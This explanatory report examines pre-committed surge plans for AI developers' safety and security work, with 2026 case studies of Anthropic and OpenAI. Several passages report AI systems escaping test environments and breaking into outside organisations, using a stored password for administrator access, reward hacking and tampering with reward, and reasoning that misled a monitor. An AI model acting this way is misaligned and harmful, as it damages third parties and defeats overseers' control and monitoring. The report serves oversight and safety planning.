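# Pre-committed plans for expanding safety and security capacity at frontier AI developers

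## What a surge plan is and what AI developers have published

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, employ specialists who test what new models can do, limit their misuse and protect them from theft. In a surge, a company temporarily expands this work by a large amount, mostly by moving people and compute (the processing capacity that trains and runs its models) from other work. A surge plan specifies, before a crisis, what triggers the expansion, who decides, how many people and how much compute move, what the company gives up in exchange and when staff return to their usual work.

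The case for writing a surge plan is that a model's capabilities, and the company's exposure with them, can jump between one release and the next, faster than the company can expand its safety and security capacity. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades nine companies, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser in the first half of 2026. It wrote working attacks on them without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. Anthropic released a safeguarded successor, Fable 5, to the public in June, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds.

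Specialist teams do not grow at that rate. A company has to find a security engineer, vet her and teach her its systems before giving her access to the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Engineers already on staff have completed most of these steps, so a surge draws on them first.

### The five parts of a plan

A complete plan has five parts. The trigger is the observable event or measurement that warrants a surge. The decision-maker is the person or body who may activate the plan. The plan has to name both because a trigger can occur without anyone activating the plan. Stages are the steps of the surge, each with its own size in people and compute. Accepted losses are the setbacks, such as a delayed model or a frozen product, that the company agrees in advance to bear. Exit criteria are the conditions that must hold before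 people and compute return to their former work.

The table fills these in for an invented firm with 3,000 staff, of whom 300 do safety and security work. Of its 100 units of compute, 55 serve customers, 41 go to research and training, and 4 go to safety and security. The 300 people and 4 units are its standing capacity, meaning what it has in normal times.

| Part | Entry in the invented firm's plan |
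|---|---|
| Trigger | A model in training finds and exploits unknown software flaws without human help in the firm's own tests, or an intruder reaches a server that holds model weights |
| Decision-maker | The head of security activates stage 1 alone; the chief executive, or a named deputy, activates stage 2 |
| Stages | Stage 1: 100 people and 4 units of compute move within a week. Stage 2: a further 200 people and 8 units move within a month |
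| Accepted costs | The next model ships up to three months late; product teams launch nothing new during stage 2; all 12 units come out of research and training |
| Exit criteria | Outside testers fail to reach the weights in two attempts a month apart, and no urgent security repair remains open |

By the end of stage 2, the invented firm has doubled its safety and security staff to 600 and quadrupled their compute to 16 units. Compute for research and training falls from 41 units to 29, a loss of more than a quarter within a month. If nobody agreed to that loss beforehand, the firm will have to argue about it during the emergency, weighing a launch date against a possible theft.

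"Safety and security" covers two different kinds of work. Safety teams test the model for dangerous capabilities, look for signs that it deceives its users or developers, study its internal workings, and build classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers) to block misuse. Security teams protect everything around the model. Anthropic (2026) gives a fair picture of their work in a list of security controls, first published in October 2024, on the page that tracks its safety policy. The controls include requiring several people to approve any access to the weights, patching every laptop, collecting logs in one place and searching them, planting fake model weights as bait for intruders, and sweeping offices for listening devices. The two kinds of work overlap when a company has to monitor its own AI agents inside its own systems. The difference matters for a surge because a researcher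 who trains models can probably help build a classifier at short notice but may be of little use in securing a network.

### If-then commitments, incident response and pauses

Most of what developers publish about future dangers consists of if-then commitments, which are promises to have a particular safeguard in place if a model has a particular dangerous capability. Companies publish these commitments in safety frameworks, the best known of which are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. An if-then commitment specifies the safeguard but not who will build it, what compute they will use, or which other project the company will delay.

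That gap matters more because companies may be unable to see far in advance which safeguards they will need. To manage the risk that AI helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, a company would want to know which steps of production a model speeds up, for which kinds of attacker, and which tests reveal it. Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that well-grounded answers may not be available until models that pose the risk exist, by which time the risk may be serious. If that is right, a developer will often learn what it has to build only shortly before it needs it. Keeping an if-then commitment then depends on the company's ability to concentrate people quickly, which is what a surge plan covers.

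Karnofsky also defends the vagueness of these early promises. He compares them to a minimum viable product, a first version that a software company releases to find out what is wrong with it, and he thinks critics should ask how often a company revises its framework instead of how rigorous the first draft was. The same argument could apply to a first surge plan, since its numbers will be guesses, but the defense is weaker in that case. People use a software product every day, and developers run dangerous-capability tests on each new model. A surge plan is tested only in a crisis or a drill, so a company that never runs drills will have no evidence for revising its plan before a crisis.

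Incident response plans are closer in tone to a surge plan but smaller in scale, because they handle one event with existing staff. When OpenAI found that an update had made GPT-4o overly flattering, it returned users to the earlier version, and it cites the episode as proof that its rollback mechanism works. On-call engineers can roll back a model within hours, and the job ends when the fault is gone. They cannot rebuild the access controls around every copy of the weights while also testing a new model that is better at breaking into systems, because that work would leave them short of staff for weeks.

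Finally, a pause stops work and adds no capacity. If the invented firm halted all research and training, it would free 41 units of compute and many engineers, but its security would improve only once it assigned them to security work. Pause proposals also tend to lack the terms that a surge plan must state. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute objects that these proposals do not define what would start a pause, what would lift it or who would judge.

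### The Future of Life Institute's findings

No public survey directly covers surge plans. The closest is a November 2025 indicator from the Future of Life Institute on control plans, which describe how a company would monitor and contain a model that pursued its own goals. The Institute found no public plan at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, and an early sketch without technical details at Google DeepMind. It reports a trigger threshold, a named incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster and a live drill only for Z.ai, a Chinese developer. Those details come from Z.ai's own questionnaire answers, and the Institute notes that the company has disclosed no formal or public plan.

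The questionnaire itself appears in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). One question offers a list of emergency measures and asks which of them the company has in place:

- a tested ability to return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours
- a tested ability to tighten safeguards or switch off particular capabilities worldwide
- at least one full live drill in the past year
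- a written emergency plan with a threshold, a named incident commander and a duty roster that covers day and night
- a 24-hour line to the relevant government agencies

The 2026 edition repeats the question and brings the indicator on control plans up to date, with evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Public control plan, November 2025 | Public control plan, 2026 edition | Emergency measures, 2026 survey |
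|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None found | Promise to log and review all critical AI-development work once AI can automate research | Refers to its published policies |
| OpenAI | None found | Live monitoring of its internal coding agents | Describes its measures in its own words |
| Google DeepMind | Early sketch | Extra safeguards where internal use of a model poses unacceptable risk | No answer shown |
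| Meta | None found | Regular assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | No answer shown |
| xAI | None found | None found | Did not return the survey |
| DeepSeek | None found | None found | Did not return the survey |
| Z.ai | None disclosed; measures self-reported | None found; safeguards self-reported | Ticks all five |
| Alibaba Cloud | None found | None found | Did not return the survey |
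| Mistral | Not assessed | None found | Did not return the survey |

Four companies thus had more to report in 2026 than half a year earlier, nearly all of it about monitoring models and assessing their risks. None of these entries includes the number of people who would respond to the alarms that monitoring produces.

OpenAI gave the most detailed written answer on emergencies. It says it has formal plans for safety incidents, thresholds for escalation, response leads and on-call rotations, but it does not mention live drills or a channel for contacting government. Z.ai's perfect score is hard to interpret because it is self-reported, the company has published no safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave it a D- overall and an F for risk assessment. Even if accurate, a perfect score would cover only two of the five parts of a surge plan, the trigger and something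 like a decision-maker (the incident commander). The question does not cover how many extra people would arrive, what work they would leave or when they would return to it.

Figures on standing capacity are almost as scarce. When the Institute asked for the size of each company's technical safety teams in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no headcount. Z.ai answered "10+" for its safety centre. It had reported 20 to 30 in the December 2025 edition, but for a different set of teams that included people working on the later stages of model training, so comparing the two figures gives little indication of whether its safety staff grew or shrank.

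### The published frameworks

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, compared twelve safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It listed nine recurring elements, including capability thresholds, protection of model weights, conditions for halting development, and accountability. Neither staffing nor compute for safety work is on the list. Several companies have since rewritten their frameworks, so the Institute's summaries and Anthropic's own text are better guides for 2026.

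Developers have worked out triggers better than the other parts of a surge plan. METR found capability thresholds in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but these thresholds require a safeguard or a review, never a transfer of staff. Developers are less consistent in specifying who makes decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the development plans that follow from it. OpenAI's leadership can override the advice of its Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives.

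Some frameworks state in one sentence what the developer will give up and roughly what must happen before it can resume. OpenAI's April 2025 framework commits the company to halt further development of a model that reaches its highest threshold, "Critical", until it has specified safeguards that meet the corresponding standard. xAI commits to shutting down an affected system until it has developed a more targeted response, although the Institute found no procedure that connects a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment. Meta has replaced "Stop" at its critical threshold with "Develop with Mitigations". The two surveys disagree about Google DeepMind. METR counted version 3.0 of the company's framework among those with conditions for halting development, while the Institute reads that version and its April 2026 successor as containing no commitment to pause. This disagreement suggests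 that people who had to act on the framework quickly might also struggle to tell whether it requires a pause.

The frameworks contain almost nothing on the remaining part, the stages. The main text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources". It also promises to resource a set of ambitious security research projects, but gives no number of people or amount of compute for either. An earlier version, in force from May 2025, was more specific, in that Anthropic expected the security standard it was then preparing to meet to take 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. At the invented firm, that would be 150 to 300 people for security and closely related work. This figure describes standing capacity and includes no rule for exceeding it.

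Going by Anthropic's main text and by METR's and the Institute's accounts of the others, none of the five frameworks contains all five parts of a surge plan. OpenAI's comes closest, with a threshold, a deciding authority, a cost and a condition for resuming, but it gives no figure for the people and compute that would build the missing safeguards in the meantime.

Companies may have fuller plans that they haven't published, and there are good reasons to keep parts of them private. Anthropic (2026) withholds passages of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public safety goals that it may change, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. The same reason would justify withholding a detailed list of who guards what and how few people are on duty on an ordinary day. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the size of each stage or the product launches a company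 is prepared to delay, since those details would help an intruder very little. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had included such details in its framework when it moved staff to security work in 2026, so outsiders had no schedule to compare the moves with.

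## How Anthropic and OpenAI moved staff and paused work in 2026

Between April and December 2026, Anthropic twice moved a large group of staff from product and research work to security and safety, and OpenAI did so at least once. Both companies also paused some training. Outsiders have to reconstruct the five parts of each response from what the companies and their employees disclosed later.

### Anthropic's security drive, April to early summer

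Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is the main record of the spring. The company published it on 31 August, after most of the work was done. In early April, its security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defenses. Mythos had become good enough that well-resourced attackers would want it. Anthropic was using so many autonomous agents internally that its usual methods of granting access and monitoring for misuse were no longer suitable, and its engineers were adding infrastructure faster than a fixed-size security effort could cover.

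That was a judgement about a trend. Anthropic does not mention a measured threshold, and a different security team could have acted on the same signs a month earlier or later. The security team then directed a company-wide effort that took precedence over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic does not explain who gave the team this authority or whether the chief executive had to approve. At the invented firm described earlier, the head of security could have moved up to 100 people without approval and would have needed the chief executive's approval to move more.

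Anthropic redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, so the number of engineers added to security alone is smaller. Researchers also rotated out of pretraining (the first stage of training, on large amounts of data) and reinforcement learning, or RL (a later stage that rewards a model for completing tasks), to work on safeguards and security. Anthropic gives no figures for researchers or compute, and it describes the reassigned group only as a portion of the company.

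Anthropic's product teams paused most new features. Each reassigned team had to meet strict exit criteria before its members could return to their earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic has not published the criteria or said what happened to the teams that took longer.

Staff cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. They set the computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, which makes it harder for a thief who reaches the weights to send them out. Internal services now have to verify each other's identity before they communicate. The teams also retired old shared systems, tightened the isolated environments in which Anthropic runs its workloads, and extended monitoring on individual machines.

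The spring teams concentrated on Anthropic's own systems and overlooked evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do, especially those run by outside firms. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live but usually ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The incidents it reported in July happened during evaluations, when a contractor's test environment was open to the internet by mistake. Most of the spring teams could meet their exit criteria without closing this gap.

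Some press coverage obscures when these changes happened. Anthropic says it began moving 150 engineers in early April and did most of its security work before July. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reported that the company "is reallocating" the engineers in an article about its response to the July incidents, so a reader could easily conclude that the incidents caused the move. Anthropic had an interest in showing that it acted early, and it published its dates only after the incidents, but nothing in the Axios article contradicts them.

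### The freeze on training environments

A second effort began in April, in a different part of Anthropic. In reinforcement learning (RL), models train in environments, each made up of a task and an automatic scorer. An environment might contain a broken program and a set of tests for the repaired version. If the model finds a way to pass the tests without repairing the program, which researchers call reward hacking, it still gets the reward, and training reinforces the cheating.

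Anthropic had seen an example in February, during RL training of Mythos Preview. The model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks with no mention of a reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Staff discarded three days of training, restarted from a version saved before the behavior appeared, and changed the training environments.

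By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to judge each flag, and defects appeared faster than staff could filter or fix them. Anthropic also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. The company tries hard to avoid this because a model trained that way may learn to hide its real reasoning.

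Anthropic therefore froze all changes to its production RL environments for roughly a month, though it does not describe this as a halt to training. The teams responsible for environment quality and monitoring rebuilt the underlying software so that every reward and environment now has to follow an agreed specification. Meanwhile, the people who had built the environments tested and repaired their own. Staff flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in the production mix for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Each repaired environment had to pass a new certification before it could enter another training run.

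Anthropic does not mention anyone joining these teams from elsewhere in its account. The freeze helped the teams by stopping new environments for a month and giving the environment builders repairs to do in the meantime. It also had the clearest exit criterion of any case in 2026. Certification applied to one environment at a time, so sound environments could return while faulty ones stayed out. The weak point was human review, because Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. In August, it was still tightening the rules for dismissing flags.

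To see how exploitable environments affect a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 real environments that a model had already exploited in training or that reviewers had found exploitable. It then tested the model in simulated incidents, with another model playing the part of the computer systems. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack simulated companies. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

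The experiment is good evidence that these environments are dangerous when concentrated, but much weaker evidence about what the freeze achieved, because flawed environments were a small share of the production mix and some were merely broken. Anthropic only suspects that its quality control may have prevented worse incidents.

### The Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's engineers

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a controlled test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had already described the intrusion on 16 July and counted "tens of thousands of automated actions", according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). The models combined several weaknesses, including previously unknown software flaws and credentials leaked online. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses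 after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reported that they also penetrated OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

Two OpenAI employees emailed executives months before the breach to warn that the company was not adequately monitoring its most advanced models during tests, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Enikos.gr's *OpenAI*. They say executives answered that testing had to go ahead as fast as possible to keep to the release schedule. OpenAI denies that it takes risks lightly and points to its internal channels for reporting safety problems. The two employees evidently had a way to report the problem, but by their account nothing obliged the executives to act on it, and OpenAI expanded its security work only after the breach.

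OpenAI opened a review with outside advisers. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that the company's existing Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks. Outsiders can check a pause of fixed length more easily than one that ends when a company decides it is ready, but a fixed length does not specify what engineers must fix before training resumes.

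In August OpenAI moved engineers to security work too. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites one person who said that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive in charge of product development, reassigned a quarter of the company's "production engineers" to improve its security infrastructure. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI later gave the same share for a slightly different group, saying that 25 per cent of its "product engineers" took part in its previous security sprint, a short period of focused work to find and fix weaknesses.

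The two accounts probably describe the same effort, but the difference between "product" and "production" engineers could matter. Product engineers usually build features for customers, while production engineers keep live systems running. Production engineers would need less training for security work, but OpenAI could less easily spare them. Without the total number of engineers, it is also hard to know how many people a quarter represents.

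OpenAI handed part of the work to its own models, which check changes to the company's code, sort almost all security alerts before a human analyst sees them, and search the company's systems for routes an attacker could take. People still make the decisions with serious consequences. To illustrate the speed this allows, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's software found 13 security issues on his personal website in about 15 minutes and spent another hour dealing with them. A personal website is far simpler than an AI developer's network, so his example is weak evidence of how many engineers such tools could replace in a surge.

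It is unclear who would normally order a move like the one in August. Employees told the New York Times that Brockman and Dane Stuckey, the head of information security, made many of the daily security decisions, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved. But it was reportedly Sottiaux who moved the engineers. Sottiaux ran product development and so probably controlled the staff that security needed.

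While security gained staff, OpenAI disbanded its standing preparedness team at the end of July, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*. The team had assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm. Senior staff in other teams took over its work on subjects such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI described the change as streamlining before its stock-market listing. The share of engineers who joined the security sprint therefore cannot show whether OpenAI's total safety and security capacity rose that summer. That would require headcounts for both kinds of work before and after, and OpenAI did not give a headcount for its safety teams when the Future of Life Institute asked.

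### Anthropic's pauses in July and August

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,000 of its own evaluation runs, and its staff found that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic reported this on 30 July. Five days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its own tests. In all these cases, testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking in order to measure what the models could do.

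Other developers had similar incidents. Meta's Muse model attacked another company, and Meta blamed a misconfigured test at Irregular, a security start-up. In September Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its internal cyber evaluations. It also paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Axios noted that the company had previously argued there would be no immediate need to pause for safety reasons as long as it followed its guardrails.

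During the pause, staff built a classifier to detect a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Engineers also moved the riskiest internal cyber tests to more strongly isolated environments, and had unreleased models try to break out so that they could fix any weaknesses this exposed.

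Anthropic also asked every outside organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Test environments should have no internet access by default, and testers should verify this before each evaluation. Prompts should state which systems are off limits. Testers should confirm that each task can be solved, because a model that faces an impossible task often looks for a workaround. In at least one earlier case, an early version of a model that was stuck on an impossible task found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system. Anthropic disclosed this in the filing for its stock-market listing, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

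Anthropic resumed work in stages. By 31 August, internal and external cyber evaluations and most RL were running again under the new rules. Some high-risk environments stayed paused until staff could review them by hand, and others had to wait for an improved classifier. Anthropic does not say how many people did this work. It presents the measures as a response to the incidents and mentions no earlier plan for them, although it readmitted environments one at a time, much as it had in the spring.

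### OpenAI's second pause

In late September OpenAI paused the training of its newest models, after agents had acted unpredictably on US federal government websites and gone beyond their assigned tasks. This was the company's second pause in three months, according to The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*. At about the same time OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Ynet's *אחרי פרשות סוכני ה-AI* reported that the model had failed to meet the company's requirements in tests, including those on staying within its permissions and telling users what it had done.

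The second pause shows that a company that moves engineers into security still needs alignment staff, who work on making a model's behavior match what people intend. The August sprint was security work, but the problems behind the September decisions lay partly in how the models behaved. Engineers can close every route out of a test environment without making a model less inclined to look for one. Some of the conduct on government websites may also have preceded the sprint, so the second pause does not establish that the sprint failed. OpenAI had disclosed no comparable move of staff into alignment work.

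On 2 November OpenAI announced plans for another security sprint, this time with researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral Systems, who would use OpenAI's models to test its defenses. It also promised to more than quadruple its payments to outsiders who report critical flaws. Exceptional findings could earn up to $172,000, according to the company's post, cited in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026).

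Three weeks earlier, US agents had arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI justified the sprint by arguing that AI is getting better at finding vulnerabilities and that defenders should use it before attackers do. It did not present the sprint as a response to the arrest. Its argument will hold for years, so staff cannot use it to decide when a sprint should start. The day after the announcement, OpenAI had still not given a date. Even so, this is the year's only case of a company announcing a temporary security effort before it began.

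### Anthropic's delayed model

Anthropic disclosed its second large move of staff first to investors and then to the wider public. In the risk section of its October filing, it said it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model to strengthen its protection against theft of model weights and other intellectual property. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), told the public on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he argued that AI companies need to slow down enough to build safely and again rejected a general halt as "both infeasible and undesirable".

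Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The delay affected one stage of one model's training, and smaller-scale research continued, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026). NDTV's headline, which described a halt to training, was therefore too strong.

*Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, by Mathur, gives the fullest account of the staff moves. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that handle reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running models after training). It was now moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders. The two groups together come to at least 125 people or so, close to the 150 engineers moved in the spring. Unlike the spring group,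 which came from product teams, this one came largely from the teams that build and run the models. Amodei also reported that the company had fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

Anthropic moved people in two groups, which is the closest any of these cases comes to having stages. It has not disclosed whether it planned the second group from the start or added it when the first proved too small.

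Amodei said that no safety or security incident, nor any credible concern that one had occurred, had prompted the decision. He said the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. If so, this was the second time in a year that Anthropic had moved staff because of a judgement about the future. There were grounds for such a judgement. A few weeks earlier METR, which had reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to an Associated Press story carried by WPXI. METR attributed much of the speed-up to AI itself. This resembles the security team's worry in April that exposure was growing faster than defenses. But when a company acts because it has raised its own standard, outsiders have no event to watch for and cannot predict when it will act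 again.

How much the delay hurt Anthropic is in dispute. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes Amodei calling six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models and that Amodei wrote of "costly delays".

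*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the blog Tech Trenches, replied that the products customers pay for had kept arriving, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. Both views have some merit. Customers would not have used the delayed model for some time anyway, so the loss will come later, and its size depends on what rivals release in the meantime. In the spring, by contrast, Anthropic had stopped most new features, and the loss was immediate.

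Anthropic will extend the delay beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. It has disclosed no more specific criteria, whereas for the spring drive it reported separate criteria for each team. The Tech Trenches blogger objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. He still believes there was some delay, because a false statement in a filing to investors carries legal risk. That inference is reasonable, but it supports the existence of a delay more than its exact length.

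In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, another newsletter writer, thezvi, read the same filing as Anthropic refusing to slow down on its own, beyond letting independent evaluators work inside the company. The delay is a small exception to that reading, since no rival had to agree to it.

Anthropic added one rule that states in advance when it applies and when it ends. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Security, alignment and safety work is exempt once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says the wait could get longer. The rule shows that the company is willing to announce such terms beforehand, but it is not a surge plan because it moves no staff or compute. Anthropic still decides for itself which models advance the frontier and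 which research counts as safety work.

### The cases compared

Only a few elements in the table clearly existed before they were needed. Anthropic already had automated monitors that flagged faulty environments, and OpenAI already had its oversight committee. The companies appear to have improvised the rest, unless they followed unpublished plans.

| Case | Trigger | Decision-maker | Stages | Costs | Exit criteria |
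|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, security drive, April to early summer | Judgement that exposure was outgrowing defenses | Security team | About 150 product engineers, plus some researchers | Most new features; some research | Set for each team; unpublished |
| Anthropic, freeze on RL environments, April | Defects outpacing repairs, which monitors already in place helped to reveal | Not named | Existing teams and environment builders | About a month without changes to environments | New certification for each repaired environment |
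| OpenAI, July to September | Hugging Face breach; later, agents' conduct on government websites | Sottiaux for the staff move, by one account; a committee already in place oversaw the review | A quarter of product or production engineers | Two weeks of RL; later, training of the newest models | A fixed length for the first pause |
| Anthropic, pauses in July and August | OpenAI's disclosure, then Anthropic's own findings | Not named | No staff figure | Cyber evaluations; several weeks of higher-risk RL | New safeguards or manual review before work resumes |
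| Anthropic, delayed model, autumn | A higher standard; no incident | Announced by the chief executive | Dozens of staff, then more than 100 | At least six weeks on the next model | January, if Anthropic is satisfied |

Nearly all the figures come from the companies themselves. Only one staff figure, OpenAI's figure of one quarter, has a separate source. That source is one unnamed person, who may have been counting a different group of engineers.

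Outsiders have examined the incidents more closely than the companies' responses to them. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days in OpenAI's offices and published an independent report on how the agents had behaved. OpenAI later dismissed the group's technical contact at the company and two other safety researchers, saying they had mishandled confidential information. The three former employees say OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its corporate interests, which the company denies. At Anthropic, independent evaluators have begun work inside the company and could in principle confirm how many people moved and when pretraining starts. But thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says the AI companies have so far given such evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual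 property.

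## Choosing the trigger

In most of the 2026 cases, a company acted because someone inside it judged that things were getting worse, and another person might have judged differently. A written trigger replaces some of that judgement with an observation that several people can check. The observation can be a model's measured capability, an incident, a ratio of workload to staff, or a date.

### Capability thresholds

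Tests can reveal a dangerous capability before anyone has used it to do harm, so a capability threshold can give early warning. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes a framework with two such thresholds, published by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI. When a model approaches a "yellow line", its developer should add protection and oversight before going further. Crossing a "red line" can lead to restrictions on development or release. A surge should start at the yellow line, because by the red line the danger it is meant to guard against already exists.

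Capability thresholds fail when people cannot agree whether a model has crossed them. Anthropic's policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in AI development. In November 2026 METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who compared the report with the policy and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's findings. His only promise about the threshold was that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating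 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

A surge that depended on this threshold would have had to rely on one outside researcher's assessment, with none yet from the company. A more exact definition might not have helped, because even if the threshold were simply a doubling of speed, METR's interval would include values above and below it. People without access to internal data had even worse information. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration.

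A plan can specify in advance how to treat unclear evidence. For example, an ambiguous result, or one that two qualified readers disagree about, could count as crossing the threshold for the first stage but not for later ones.

### Incidents that nobody notices

An incident trigger needs no forecast. It also leaves less to argue about, provided that someone notices the incident.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing its own transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face breach gave it a reason to look. Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, and by the next day it had identified three break-ins that had happened months earlier.

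Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, pressed the company on that delay. He and dozens of other members of Congress had written to Anthropic and OpenAI on 10 August, according to Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Anthropic replied on 24 August, and Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient in a second letter on 2 September. He wrote that, by Anthropic's account, the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months, and that nothing in the reply suggested the company's systems would ever have caught it. He asked again whether anyone had noticed unexpected network traffic before 23 July, and whether Anthropic could now affirm there had been only three incidents.

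A week after the letter, Anthropic published a longer assessment that disclosed a fourth incident, a break-in from January 2026 by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. OODA Loop's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* noted that the company had found it only in August. The July search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, and staff came across them while gathering material for METR. The incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, more than twice as long as the delay Casar complained about.

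The January break-in came before Anthropic's April security drive, which overlooked evaluations. If someone had found the break-in within a few weeks, an incident trigger could have started a surge before April and sent people to the area the drive missed.

Waiting for victims to complain would not have helped. Anthropic was able to reach two of the three organisations affected by the first three incidents, and neither had detected the activity. According to OpenAI's own report, cited by Casar, an internal team observed unauthorised communication between models in late May, but nobody escalated its significance. A trigger worded as "a confirmed break-in" would not have fired on that early warning.

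A better definition would cover near misses, unexplained network connections from a test environment, and serious incidents at other developers. The last of these prompted Anthropic's review in July.

Better monitors can shorten the delay, but some rely on the model's description of what it is doing. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its live monitors reliably caught this kind of behavior. A separate set that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the case in which Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public registry. The reasoning firmly asserted that the model was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. An incident trigger should therefore also draw on evidence that the model does not write, such as network logs.

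### Workload ratios and dates

A workload ratio compares how fast problems arrive with how fast staff resolve them. Anthropic froze training environments because flawed ones were appearing faster than people could repair them, although the company has not described a numerical trigger. Suppose that monitors at the invented firm flag 60 environments a week and reviewers resolve 40. The ratio is 1.5, and after four weeks 80 flags are waiting. The plan might activate stage 1 whenever the ratio stays above 1.2 for four weeks.

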